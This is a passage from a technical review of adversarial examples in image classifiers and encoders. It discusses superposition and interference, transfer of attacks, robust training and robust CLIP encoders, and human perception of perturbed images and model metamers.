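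Suppose the source class has direction $(1,0)$, the target has $(0,1)$ and a third class has $(1,1)/\sqrt2$. The third class's overlap with the target direction minus the source direction, $(-1,1)$, is zero, so the best attack doesn't change the evidence for the third class. If the third class's direction is $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ instead, the overlap is −1.41, compared with 1 for the target and −1 for the source. An attack meant to turn the source into the target then changes the evidence for the third class most, by lowering it.

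PGD found almost the same perturbations as the formula predicted. The cosine similarity with the predicted direction was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 in 10, and 0.92 for 90 in 30, while random directions scored 0. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the formula holds for any linear network of this kind, with or without overlap, and PGD follows the gradient, which depends on the same differences between class directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), makes a similar point, that the formula alone does not establish that superposition causes the vulnerability.

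The control experiments are more convincing. When Stevinson and colleagues gave the network as many dimensions as classes, the class directions ended up at right angles to each other. In 1,000 attacks on this network, its answer never changed unless the correct answer changed too. With two dimensions, robust accuracy was 98.7% for two classes, 75.8% for four, 31.0% for six and 11.1% for eight. With five dimensions, robust accuracy fell from 92.0% for five classes to 33.5% for twenty.

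These results show that interference can produce adversarial examples by itself. But the task largely excludes other causes, because every input is valid evidence for one class and no faint pattern predicts a different class from the one the larger inputs indicate. Stevinson and colleagues describe superposition as a "sufficient (though not necessary)" condition for vulnerability.

### Why some perturbations transfer

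The same model could explain why attacks transfer between networks. Rotating all of a network's feature directions together doesn't change how much any two of them overlap, so two networks that differ only by a rotation have the same best attacks. Whether separately trained networks arrange their features the same way depends on the data.

Stevinson and colleagues trained networks on seven classes in two dimensions, starting from different random weights. When the inputs varied independently, the networks arranged the classes differently and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the inputs occurred in pairs, transfer rose to 33%. When all the classes followed a common cycle, so that neighbouring ones often occurred together, the arrangements became nearly identical and transfer reached 98%.

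Overlaps between features could account for both kinds of perturbation that Nakkiran and Crawford and colleagues found. Overlaps dictated by the data would produce perturbations that fool many networks, while accidental overlaps would produce perturbations that fool only one. But because the superposition account can explain both successful and failed transfer, it is hard to refute with transfer results alone. Researchers could test it properly by measuring the overlaps first and using them to predict which perturbations transfer. Stevinson and colleagues compared the arrangements of features directly in toy networks, but they did not compare them with transfer between image classifiers.

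### Narrowing the last layer of an image classifier

To test the idea on photographs, Stevinson and colleagues added a narrow layer just before the class scores of a vision transformer and trained the whole network on CIFAR-10. With only two dimensions for ten classes, the class directions have to overlap heavily. For each successful attack, the researchers compared two profiles. The first measures how strongly the pixel changes push each class score, estimated from the gradients at the original image. The second is the overlap of each class direction with $w_t-w_s$, computed from the last layer's weights alone. They left out the source and target classes because the attack largely determines their values.

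The table gives average results at a budget of 2/255. Accuracy is in per cent.

| Dimensions | Average overlap of class directions | Correlation of the two profiles | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2 | 12.9 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5 | 13.4 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1 | 13.8 |

In a network with a tight bottleneck, an attack that changes an image's classification from truck to car also lowers the horse score and raises the ship score, as predicted from the weights. The correlation between predicted and observed score changes falls steadily as the bottleneck layer widens. It also fell on CIFAR-100, from 0.61 to 0.34, and in ResNet-50 and one other architecture.

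The correlation is high partly because the layer is narrow. A two-dimensional embedding can only move in a plane, and any successful attack has to move it roughly from the source towards the target. That movement determines how the other eight scores change. The correlation of 0.89 therefore shows that a narrow layer makes the class scores change together, which is true whether the attack exploits superposed features or something earlier in the network.

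The last column is a bigger problem for the account. Widening the layer from two to ten dimensions cut the average overlap by four fifths, which left little to remove, since the overlap was then close to the 0.11 that neural collapse gives ten classes. Yet accuracy under attack barely rose. Among the pictures that the network classified correctly before the attack, the share it still classified correctly under attack fell from about 20% to 15%. Stevinson and colleagues use the same figures to argue that the vulnerability does not simply reflect a lack of capacity, because accuracy on blurred and noisy pictures rose from 50.2% to 77.2% as the layer widened. That seems right, but the figures also suggest that overlap between class directions is not the main cause. Interference in earlier layers could still be the main cause, because the experiment did not change those layers.

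A network can develop a bottleneck that nobody designed, because weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, makes it use fewer of its available dimensions. When Stevinson and colleagues strengthened the penalty in a vision transformer with 384 dimensions, the number needed to capture 95% of the variation fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between the two profiles rose from 0.14 to 0.79. The lower correlation came from the weakest penalty, which they also used in their main experiments, so the effect is modest unless the penalty is unusually strong.

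The overlaps may also be inconsistent across very accurate networks. Separately trained CIFAR-10 networks arranged their classes similarly, with "cat" near "dog". But when Stevinson and colleagues started from a network pretrained on millions of ImageNet pictures, accuracy was close to 100%, the classes were almost equally spaced, and their order differed at random between runs. Shared overlaps at the last layer can't easily explain transfer between networks like these.

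### Estimating superposition in ordinary networks

To measure superposition in hidden layers, researchers have to estimate the features. They usually use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activity as a sum of a few directions from a large collection. They treat those directions as approximate features.

Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on an ordinary ImageNet ResNet18 and on adversarially trained versions of it. With the same number of directions active at once, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take the smaller error as a sign of less superposition and say they know of no other cause. But adversarial training also discourages a network from using fine detail. If the network drops some of its non-robust features, an autoencoder should reconstruct the remaining activity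 more accurately, whatever the angles between the feature directions.

They also found that in the ResNet18's last stage, unaltered pictures activated 126 directions on average and PGD pictures activated 351, about 2.8 times as many. This is consistent with the attack raising many features a little. But a one-step attack raised the count only to 128, and an autoencoder trained on ordinary pictures might need many directions to describe any unfamiliar activity.

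Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested whether adversarial training always reduces superposition. They calculated each autoencoder feature's share $p_i$ of the total activity and converted the shares into an effective number of features:

$$F=e^{H(p)},\qquad H(p)=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$$

Two equally active features give $F=2$. If one of the two has 99% of the activity, $F$ is about 1.06. The paper's measure of superposition is $F$ divided by the number of neurons.

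Adversarial training raised the effective number of features to as much as twice its original value in tasks with two classes, but lowered it by up to 60% in tasks with ten. Wide networks tended to gain features and narrow ones to lose them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, early layers lost features while deeper layers gained many. Bereska and colleagues conclude that the results contradict the idea that superposition causes vulnerability.

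These results contradict the prediction that robust training always reduces the number of features. They are less decisive about interference, because $F$ counts active features and does not measure the angles between them. A wide layer with spare dimensions can add features at right angles to the existing ones without adding interference. Shi and colleagues conclude that controlled examples link shared directions to vulnerability, but that it is still unknown how common this mechanism is in ordinary deep networks or whether vulnerability requires it.

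### What labelled features do when a picture moves

Another approach is to find a part of the network that seems to detect something we can name, and watch it during an attack. In *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, Dong and colleagues perturbed each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures towards ten unlikely classes, fooling AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18 at once. They then looked at the real and perturbed pictures that activated each unit most strongly.

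One unit in a late layer of VGG-16 appeared to detect birds' heads in real pictures. It also responded strongly to perturbed pictures of other objects, most of which the network misclassified as birds. Perturbed pictures of birds did not activate it. Across units, the more specific a unit's apparent meaning, the more its response to perturbed pictures followed the target class instead of the visible object.

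Dong and colleagues conclude that such units do not truly detect objects. A milder interpretation is that the unit detects birds' heads well enough in ordinary photographs, but interference from other features activates it in perturbed ones. The experiment's results are consistent with both interpretations. The attack changes the image in whatever way raises the bird score, so it will tend to activate any units that contribute to that score, whether they respond to overlapping features, a faint feather texture or a pattern nobody could describe.

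The overall representations moved as well. In the last convolutional layer, perturbed pictures were 20 to 27% closer to real pictures of the target class than the two classes usually are to each other, though they were still not quite typical. Dong and colleagues fitted a Gaussian distribution to each class and measured how well each picture matched the class the network gave it. Perturbed pictures matched worse than real ones in 82 to 93% of comparisons, depending on the network.

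Linear probes, simple classifiers that each detect one concept in a layer's activity, offer a similar test for CLIP. In a small exploratory experiment with pictures of fruit and vegetables, perturbing a lemon until CLIP classified it as a tomato made the probe for an oval shape stop responding in the last layer and the probe for a sphere start. The sphere probe's output did not change in the first and middle layers. When the target was a banana, the output of the probe for yellow stayed the same throughout, as expected, since both fruits are yellow.

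The attack apparently changes concepts that distinguish the two classes and leaves shared ones unchanged. But a probe that learned "sphere" from labelled fruit may partly detect the particular fruits that are round. Such a probe would respond once the image's embedding moved into the tomato cluster, even if CLIP didn't represent shape separately.

Sparse autoencoders don't require the experimenter to choose concepts in advance. Stevinson and colleagues used existing autoencoders for a CLIP model, which represent 768 dimensions with 49,152 directions. They tested them on 10,000 pairs of original and successfully attacked pictures, with a perturbation budget of about 5/255. They first replaced a layer's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction and ran the rest of the network on it. Accuracy on the attacked pictures recovered to only 1 or 2% when they did this at the earlier layers they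 tested, and to 11% at the last.

The reconstruction therefore preserves most of what makes the attack work, even though it uses only directions learned from ordinary activity. This is consistent with the attack acting through combinations of real features. However, an autoencoder with 64 directions per dimension can approximate many movements, so the reconstruction could also preserve a quirk of the network. Stevinson and colleagues call their comparison of individual features preliminary.

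Other recent work offers only hints. *What's Pulling the Strings?* (2025) reports that when a one-step attack turned CIFAR-10 aeroplanes into birds, the measured strength of the concept "Airplane" shifted only slightly, while "Body" and "Sky" changed more. Such attacks could therefore work partly through features related to the background and parts of the object, but the result covers only one pair of classes. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) used autoencoder features to defend CLIP against typographic attacks, which place misleading words in the picture. Because people can see those words, the result does not show which features an invisible change affects.

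### Telling interference from non-robust features

Gorton and Lewis also suggest that classifiers can learn from the relabelled images of Ilyas and colleagues because the perturbations contain interfering combinations of features that are useful in their own right.

In the wheel example, the best attack raises the wheel feature and 1,000 others in proportion to their overlaps with it. The wheel feature accounts for 1/3.5, or 29%, of the squared length of the change. If the experimenter relabels the picture "truck", a new network could learn from the faint trace of real wheels in it. The other 71% consists of features that may have nothing to do with trucks, and learning those would not help the network recognize real ones. Superposition is therefore compatible with the relabelling result, but it doesn't predict the new classifier's accuracy, which depends on how much of each perturbation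 consists of features that really go with the target class.

For Ilyas and colleagues, whether a feature is fragile depends on the images and the perturbation budget. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on whether its direction overlaps those that decide the class. The two accounts also lead to different predictions about the features whose activation a perturbation increases. If those features are non-robust but predictive, they should be more common in real photographs of the target class, whereas if the perturbation works by interference, many of them should be no more common there than in other photographs.

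None of these experiments tested that difference. An experimenter could use sparse autoencoders trained on CLIP to list the features that a perturbation raises, then count how often each appears in ordinary pictures of the target class. A clear excess of features unrelated to the class would favour interference, especially if changing the overlaps between features also changed which perturbations worked. A mixed result would be hard to interpret because the autoencoder's features are only estimates.

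Interference between meaningful features also can't fully explain representation matching, because Sabour and colleagues produced it in untrained copies of CaffeNet, which had no learned features that could share dimensions.

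## Encoders trained to resist small perturbations

When an encoder is adversarially trained, altering an image to match a guide image's representation also makes it look like the guide. Ilyas and colleagues used this effect to rebuild CIFAR-10. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) studied it in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* and argued that robust encoders represent images using features closer to those people use.

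### Recovering a picture from its embedding

Engstrom and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet and on a restricted version with nine broad classes. The perturbations used in training had a maximum length of 3, which corresponds to a typical change of about two brightness steps per pixel value. They then altered a picture over 10,000 gradient steps to match the embedding of a guide image, with no effective limit on how much the picture could change.

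With the robust encoder, the search produced a picture with the guide's main visible features, though not an exact copy, whether it started from another photograph or from random noise. With the standard encoder, a search that started from a photograph usually changed its appearance very little, and one that started from noise produced a meaningless pattern.

The robust encoder also gave recognisable results for guides from classes missing from its training set, so the search was not simply reproducing a typical member of a known class. When the target was a mixture of the embeddings of two photographs, the search produced a plausible intermediate picture, without the double-exposure look of averaged pixels.

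In another test, the researchers limited how far the picture could move from its source. With the standard encoder, a small limit still let the picture's embedding come close to the guide's. With the robust encoder, the embeddings stayed well apart until the limit was much larger than the perturbations used in training. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that two pictures may have to look alike for a robust encoder to give them similar embeddings. That goes further than the evidence, because a gradient search can miss pairs that look different but have similar embeddings. The researchers also judged the pictures by eye. Asking people to identify such matched pictures, known as model metamers, is a stronger test.

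### Why the search now makes visible changes

The search mostly changes the patterns in an image to which the embedding is most sensitive. Adversarial training makes the embedding less sensitive to faint patterns, so the search has to make large changes to the patterns that still affect the embedding.

In the earlier example with two measurements, following the gradient until the standard classifier's score moves from one class's average to the other's raises the visible measurement, $x_1$, by only 0.006 and the invisible one, $x_2$, by 0.25. Doing the same with the robust classifier raises both by 1.1, so the visible measurement changes about 175 times as much as with the standard classifier.

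The invisible measurement also ends up far larger than usual, so a picture rebuilt with a robust encoder can show the guide clearly and still contain something that people don't notice and real photographs lack.

### Single numbers with visible meanings

Engstrom and colleagues also altered images to make a single coordinate of the embedding as large as possible. With the robust encoder, maximizing the same coordinate tended to produce the same visible feature from different starting images. The feature also appeared in the real test photographs with the highest values for that coordinate, which suggests that it was not an artifact of the search.

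This gives a simple way to edit pictures. The researchers raised one number in the embedding until it exceeded all the others, which added stripes to one set of photographs and red limbs to another while keeping most of the original content.

The same search on a standard network easily raises the chosen number, but the pictures usually look meaningless. Other methods add rules about what a natural picture should look like, which makes the pictures more attractive but also makes it hard to know how much of the result comes from the network and how much from the rules.

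### Animals and vehicles

Adversarial training also seems to change how classes are arranged relative to one another. In *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models*, Bai, Yan and colleagues (2021) reduced trained networks to their linear parts by removing the activation functions and batch normalization (a rescaling step) and replacing maximum pooling, which keeps the largest of several neighbouring values, with averaging. The resulting network computes each class score as a weighted sum of the image's pixel values, so each class has a single list with one weight per pixel value. They then calculated the cosine between every pair of lists.

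For adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10, the cosines formed two blocks, one for the six animal classes and one for the four vehicle classes. Values were close to 1 within each block and close to −1 between the two. The blocks were much less distinct in standard networks. The pattern appeared in two architectures and on three other datasets.

Bai and colleagues see this as a sign that robust networks extract more meaningful features. But if all the cosines are close to 1 or −1, the ten lists lie almost along one line, so the stripped-down network computes little more than a single animal-versus-vehicle score and can hardly distinguish a cat from a dog. The blocks also appeared in an adversarially trained, purely linear classifier that got only 29.2% of ordinary pictures right. Such a classifier can only weigh the colour and brightness of each pixel, so the split may come from something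 as coarse as typical backgrounds.

The distances between class means in the full networks are more relevant to embeddings, and they showed a similar grouping. The grouping could partly reflect how closely each network fitted its training images, since full neural collapse removes it.

Untargeted PGD attacks on the robust network followed the same division between animals and vehicles. They often moved an image from one animal class to another, but almost never from an animal class to a vehicle class or the reverse. When such a network fails, the image therefore usually moves to a related cluster.

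### Recognising new kinds of a known category

If robust networks group related classes together, they should be better at assigning unfamiliar classes to the right group. Bai and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes are sorted into broader categories. They trained networks on some classes from each category, then tested whether the networks could assign images from the remaining classes to the correct category. The table gives accuracy on those remaining classes in per cent. The last column shows results with an added penalty that pulls together the network's outputs for classes in the same category.

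| Network | Standard | Adversarial training | With clustering penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 71.8 | 72.8 | 75.3 |
| ResNet-18 | 80.8 | 82.5 | 84.8 |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.3 | 81.0 | 85.3 |

Adversarial training improved results by one to four points, although it slightly lowered accuracy on the familiar classes. The further gain in the last column is weaker evidence about robustness, because the penalty gives the network information about which classes belong together. After the networks had some training on the unfamiliar classes, the robust ResNet-18's advantage over the standard one shrank to 0.15 points.

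Tighter clusters alone do little for robustness. Adding the penalty to adversarial training on CIFAR-10 raised the best robust accuracy only from 46.6% to 47.2%. ClusTR, a method that trains networks to form clusters, classifies 91.0% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly but 0.00% under attack, according to RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests published defences with AutoAttack.

### Robust versions of CLIP

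Training CLIP adversarially from the start takes a great deal of computing, so most work adapts an existing model, as *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) explains. One method, FARE, needs neither labels nor captions. It keeps a copy of the original encoder, $\phi_{\text{orig}}$, and trains the new encoder $\phi$ to give a perturbed picture the embedding that the original gave the unperturbed one:

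$$\min_{\phi}\ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \lVert\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)-\phi(x+\delta)\rVert_2^2$$

Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, used FARE with a budget of 4/255 on several CLIP encoders and on DINO, the first model in the series that led to DINOv3. Starting from a plain grey image, they searched for a picture whose embedding matched that of a photograph. The search produced noise with standard CLIP, but a picture with the photograph's content with the robust version.

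FARE is particularly informative about clusters because it is designed to leave the embedding of every ordinary photograph unchanged. Two encoders can therefore place photographs in roughly the same clusters while responding to quite different patterns, and the difference would not be visible in the clusters.

The embeddings do move somewhat, apparently in a helpful direction. Croce and colleagues tested the encoders on NIGHTS, a dataset in which people judged which of two pictures was more like a third. The table shows how often each encoder agreed with the human judgments before and after a 4/255 attack on the third picture. Guessing would produce 50% agreement on the unaltered pictures.

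| Encoder | Unaltered | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.1 | 0.0 |
| CLIP with FARE | 91.1 | 71.8 |
| DINO | 90.2 | 1.1 |
| DINO with FARE | 90.9 | 72.2 |

The CLIP rows suggest that robustness brings distances in embedding space closer to human judgements of similarity, but the DINO rows limit that conclusion. Standard DINO matched human judgements almost as often as robust CLIP did, yet an invisible perturbation could reverse nearly all of its answers. Matching human judgements on ordinary pictures is therefore poor evidence that an encoder uses features people can see.

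Robust CLIP encoders still make many mistakes. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), a version trained on perturbed web images and their captions averaged 56.1% accuracy over 14 datasets, and 33.6% under AutoAttack at a budget of only 1/255. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) found that adversarial fine-tuning makes the encoder much less sensitive to random noise. That is the purpose of the training, but the encoder may also lose fine detail that helps distinguish similar classes.

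Attackers can also target the text encoder. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) made it more robust as well, but trained it separately from the image encoder and did not test attacks that alter an image and its text together.

### Accuracy, budgets and remaining attacks

Under attack, robust networks misclassify a large minority of the pictures they otherwise classify correctly. The table gives the best robust accuracies listed by RobustBench as of April 2026 for the two CIFAR datasets, and the best ImageNet result in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). The last column gives Bunzel's estimate, in percentage points, of the average accuracy on ordinary pictures that robust networks lose compared with standard networks of exactly the same design. All other figures are percentages.

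| Dataset and budget | Ordinary pictures | Under attack | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.7 | 73.7 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 75.2 | 42.7 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.8 | 62.1 | 8.5 |

None of these networks is newer than 2024. The ImageNet figure may also be slightly too high. It comes from MeanSparse, a modification that removes small variations in a trained network's activity. On CIFAR-10, MeanSparse seemed to raise robust accuracy to 75.3%, but a stronger attack brought it down to 73.1%. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench shows a similar drop, from 44.8% to 42.3%.

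Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) hold the CIFAR-10 record for accuracy under attack, with a network trained on hundreds of millions of synthetic images (*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*). They predict from results on many smaller networks that this accuracy will level off near 90%, however much computing the training uses. Reaching that level with current methods would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time.

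Part of the remaining gap comes from the size of the perturbation budget. A perturbation designed to fool a robust network tends to add visible features of the wrong class, and in a small CIFAR-10 image a change of 8/255 is sometimes enough to alter what people see. Bartoldson and colleagues judged that 727 of the 2,629 images that fooled their network no longer clearly showed the labelled object. The study was small, with judgments from three team members and GPT-4, but it suggests that perfect robust accuracy at this budget is not a sensible goal.

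Protection also weakens quickly when changes exceed the size limit used in training, as in the tests by Crawford and colleagues. It can also weaken under a different type of limit. Croce and colleagues trained a larger CLIP encoder to resist attacks that limited the change to each pixel value. Its agreement with people on NIGHTS fell to 65.4% under an attack of that type, and to 52.2% under one that limited the total length of the change to 3. The two attacks did about equal damage to the smaller encoder in the table above, so robustness sometimes carries over between types of limit.

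### Recognisable pictures and shared boundaries

The rebuilt pictures show that a robust embedding contains a good deal of visible information about a photograph. This doesn't prove that robust clusters are interpretable, because a network could use visible features and still place the boundary of "dog" very differently from people.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, looked for such differences in 18 CIFAR-10 networks. They started from random noise and changed it until the network gave a chosen class a probability above 90%. They repeated this many times for each class and measured in how many directions the resulting images varied, using the participation ratio:

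$$d=\frac{\left(\sum_j\lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

Here $\lambda_j$ is the variance along direction $j$. If the variation is spread equally over ten directions, $d=10$, and if almost all of it is in one direction, $d$ is close to 1. For real photographs of a class, $d$ was about 10. It was about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072, for images from a standard network, and still about 250 for images from the most robust networks.

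These numbers exaggerate the mismatch. A tiny change is enough for a standard network, so the resulting images are little more than the noise they started as, which varies in every direction. The dog photographs in CIFAR-10 are also only a small part of the images people would recognise as dogs, which include drawings and grainy or oddly coloured pictures.

Nearly all of the images looked like noise to a person, even those from fairly robust networks. A network with 43% robust accuracy produced nothing recognisable for any class, while one with 71% produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer, but not convincing examples of most other classes. Robust networks typically assign a probability of only 60 to 70% to the correct class for real test photographs that they classify correctly, so they assigned higher probabilities to these images than to most real ones.

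Engstrom and colleagues also started from noise but got recognisable pictures, probably because their search had a much more specific target. It had to match all 2,048 numbers in a photograph's embedding, and much of the visible detail in the result comes from that photograph. Raising the probability of "dog" only requires the dog score to exceed the others by enough, and Salvatore and colleagues' search stopped as soon as it did. The networks and datasets also differed, so the comparison isn't exact.

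The same kind of disagreement can occur in the two-measurement example. A robust classifier that adds $x_1$ and $x_2$ puts a picture with $x_1=-0.5$ and $x_2=0.8$ in the class $y=+1$, while a person who sees only $x_1$ puts it in the other class. Natural pictures almost never have an $x_2$ this large, so the classifier and the person would rarely disagree on photographs. Similarly, ears and fur might explain well why a robust encoder groups photographs of dogs together, without predicting which other images it would place among them.

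## What human observers can see in perturbed images

In most experiments so far, the researchers themselves looked at the images and judged the perturbation invisible. Others have tested volunteers, and the results depend on the task.

### Noticing, naming and being biased

A person may notice a perturbation, meaning that they can tell an altered picture from an unaltered one. They may also name it by working out which class it points to, such as "truck" for a faint grain over a photograph of a dog. It can also bias them, so that in a forced choice they pick "truck" slightly more often than chance, perhaps while feeling that they are only guessing.

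Whether people notice a perturbation depends mostly on its size. The best-known adversarial image is a panda that a network classifies as a gibbon. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that its perturbation is smaller than one brightness step, so an ordinary image file cannot store it. The usual budget of 8/255 allows changes of up to eight brightness steps. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a survey in which 330 people judged whether single images were perturbed, at budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. The survey's example of a "highly perturbed" image used 8/255.

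The formal account of non-robust features doesn't require people to lack any of these abilities, because it defines features by the perturbation budget, not by what people can see. The further claim that clusters depend on patterns people cannot perceive mainly requires that people be unable to tell which class a perturbation points to. If they could tell, an explanation of the cluster could mention the pattern. They may still see the change, just as someone can see grain all over a photograph without connecting it with trucks. A weak bias toward the class is also compatible with the claim, but a strong one would suggest that people use the same patterns as the network.

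### Errors after a very short look

Elsayed and colleagues tested whether perturbations designed to mislead neural networks also mislead people. They showed 38 volunteers photographs for 63 or 71 milliseconds, each followed by a burst of random black-and-white patterns to interrupt further processing. The volunteers then chose between two classes: cat or dog, spider or snake, broccoli or cabbage. People make mistakes on ordinary photographs at this speed, which makes a small effect from the perturbations easier to measure.

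The perturbations changed pixel values by up to 32 brightness steps, four times the usual limit. The researchers made them large enough to notice, but small enough that someone with unlimited time would still name the right animal or vegetable. They optimized the perturbations to fool ten networks at once, each fitted with an extra layer that blurs the edges of the picture as the eye does. As a control, they added the same perturbations upside down. The upright versions fooled two further networks between 57% and 89% of the time, while the flipped ones changed less than 1.5% of those networks' answers.

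People also made more errors with the upright perturbations than with the flipped ones. Accuracy was lower for 22 of 35 people in the cat-and-dog sessions, 16 of 24 with spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 with vegetables. In a later analysis of the same data, the average increase in errors was between 4 and 9 percentage points.

In another condition, neither answer was correct. A volunteer might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between cat and dog. In all three groups, volunteers chose the targeted class more than half the time, so the perturbations did more than degrade the images.

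Part of the increase in errors may still come from perturbations covering up important details. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) repeated the cat-and-dog test with 50 people and no time limit. The error rate was 13.5% with the upright perturbations and 8.9% with the flipped ones. Elsayed and colleagues noticed that the perturbations broke up edges, created new ones and altered textures, all of which a person can see. The experiment is good evidence that people and networks share some sensitivities, but it provides little evidence about changes too small to see.

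### Guessing the machine's answer

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, told people that a machine had given some pictures surprising labels and asked them to guess the labels. Across eight experiments with 1,800 people, 81% to 98% of participants guessed the machine's labels more often than expected by chance.

That measure counts how many people agreed with the machine rather than how often they agreed. In one version, with 48 pictures and 48 possible labels, people counted as agreeing if they matched the machine on two pictures. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers calculated in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) that blindfolded participants would have scored about 45% by this method. None of the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments matched the machine on half the pictures. The table gives the average percentage of pictures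 on which people and the machine agreed, as Dujmović and colleagues recalculated it.

| Pictures | Agreement | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial patterns, two labels | 74.2 | 50 |
| Artificial patterns, 48 labels | 10.1 | 2.1 |
| Patterns like television static | 29.0 | 12.5 |
| Altered handwritten digits | 16.0 | 11.1 |
| Photographs with a noisy patch in one corner | 73.5 | 50 |
| Objects with altered surface textures | 59.6 | 50 |

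Agreement also depended on the wrong answers offered. One pattern, which a network labelled "volcano", contained a bright orange curve. People can reach that answer by elimination if the other labels have nothing to do with orange curves. Dujmović and colleagues showed ten of the patterns to two groups of 100 people, with four labels for each pattern. With random alternatives, people agreed with the network 49.8% of the time. With alternatives that also fitted the visible shapes and colours, such as "lighter" and "missile" for the curve, they agreed 28.5% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. When the researchers generated their own static-like patterns, people did no better than chance on any of them.

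Most of these pictures were not slightly altered photographs, and the noisy corner patches were easy to see. Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could find the gibbon in the panda image. They attribute this to the limits of human eyes and computer screens, and think it reveals little about how people recognise objects. Dujmović and colleagues reply that networks also fail when an object's colour or pose changes in ways anyone can see. This disagreement matters less for the semantic clusters, because people cannot perceive a pattern too fine for the eye, whatever that reveals about how they recognise objects.

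### A small bias with unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues came closest to testing ordinary perturbations, with budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 brightness steps and no time limit. In one of their experiments, 389 people saw two copies of the same photograph side by side. One copy was perturbed towards a class such as "cat", and the other towards a different class such as "truck". Neither class matched the photograph, which might show an omelette. In some blocks of trials, participants chose the copy that looked more like a cat, and in others the copy that looked more like a truck.

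At a perturbation budget of 2, people chose the copy that the perturbation favoured 52% of the time, 2 percentage points above chance. A network not used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. Each person made 96 judgments, or about 24 at each budget if all four were equally common, so the bias changed roughly half a choice per person at this budget. It was detectable only because so many people took part. Averaged over all four budgets, the human bias was between 5 and 7 percentage points.

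The design rules out a general preference for the sharper or less distorted copy, because people would then have chosen the same copy whatever the question. The effect also does not seem to come from a few unusual pictures. When simply asked what the perturbed photographs showed, people rarely misclassified them, even at a perturbation budget of 16.

The experiment is weaker evidence that the bias is unconscious. People could compare the copies for as long as they liked, and some may have seen a hint of an ear or a wheel. In a related experiment that used mirrored perturbations as the control, the targeted copies looked more distorted. However, the more conspicuous perturbations did not bias people noticeably more.

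The 52% may be too high for a typical perturbation of the same size made against a single network. The researchers' perturbations had to fool six networks at once and keep working when the picture was rotated, resized or shifted. This favours patterns that many networks share over quirks of one network, and may produce more visible structure than an ordinary PGD attack. In an informal example, Elsayed and colleagues perturbed a picture of a cat that already looked a little like a dog, and the result looked much less like a dog when they used fewer networks.

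Veerabadran and colleagues also made perturbations of up to 16 steps with convolutional networks and with transformers, then asked people which perturbed image looked more like the target class. People chose the transformers' images more often. The transformers' perturbations contained more edges, and people tended to choose the image whose perturbation had more of them, although the correlation was only 0.16. This fits the view of Springer and colleagues that some non-robust features are faint pieces of visible things.

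*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) reports that small perturbations made with adversarially trained networks can strongly change which category people see, and can steer them to a chosen one. Perturbations from standard networks did not do this. Some small changes can therefore alter what people see, but standard networks are poor at identifying them.

### Pictures that only the network recognises

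Perturbation experiments test for small image changes that an encoder responds to strongly, while the reverse test uses metamers to find large changes that it barely responds to. Metamers are physically different stimuli that a system responds to in the same way, such as two mixtures of light that people see as the same yellow. A model metamer is an image that produces almost the same activity in a network as a given photograph, whatever it looks like to people.

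An encoder can fail one test and pass the other. If an encoder output only a picture's average brightness, small changes to the picture would hardly affect it, but countless unrelated pictures would be metamers, meaning they produce the same output. An encoder that kept every pixel value but greatly amplified faint textures would have no metamers, yet a small perturbation could change its output a lot.

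In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) began with random noise and changed it over 24,000 gradient steps to minimise

$$\frac{\lVert A-A'\rVert}{\lVert A\rVert}$$

where $A$ is a layer's activity for the photograph and $A'$ its activity for the changing picture. They kept a result only if the match was far better than between random pairs of photographs and the network gave both pictures the same label. About 20 people in each experiment then saw photographs and metamers for 300 milliseconds each and chose among 16 categories, so guessing would be right 6.25% of the time.

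The search for metamers is essentially representation matching from a different starting point. Sabour and colleagues' altered car is close to a metamer of the dog photograph, although people see a car. Feather and colleagues did not require their metamers to resemble a different image, so people could have recognised them if the network had kept the information needed for recognition.

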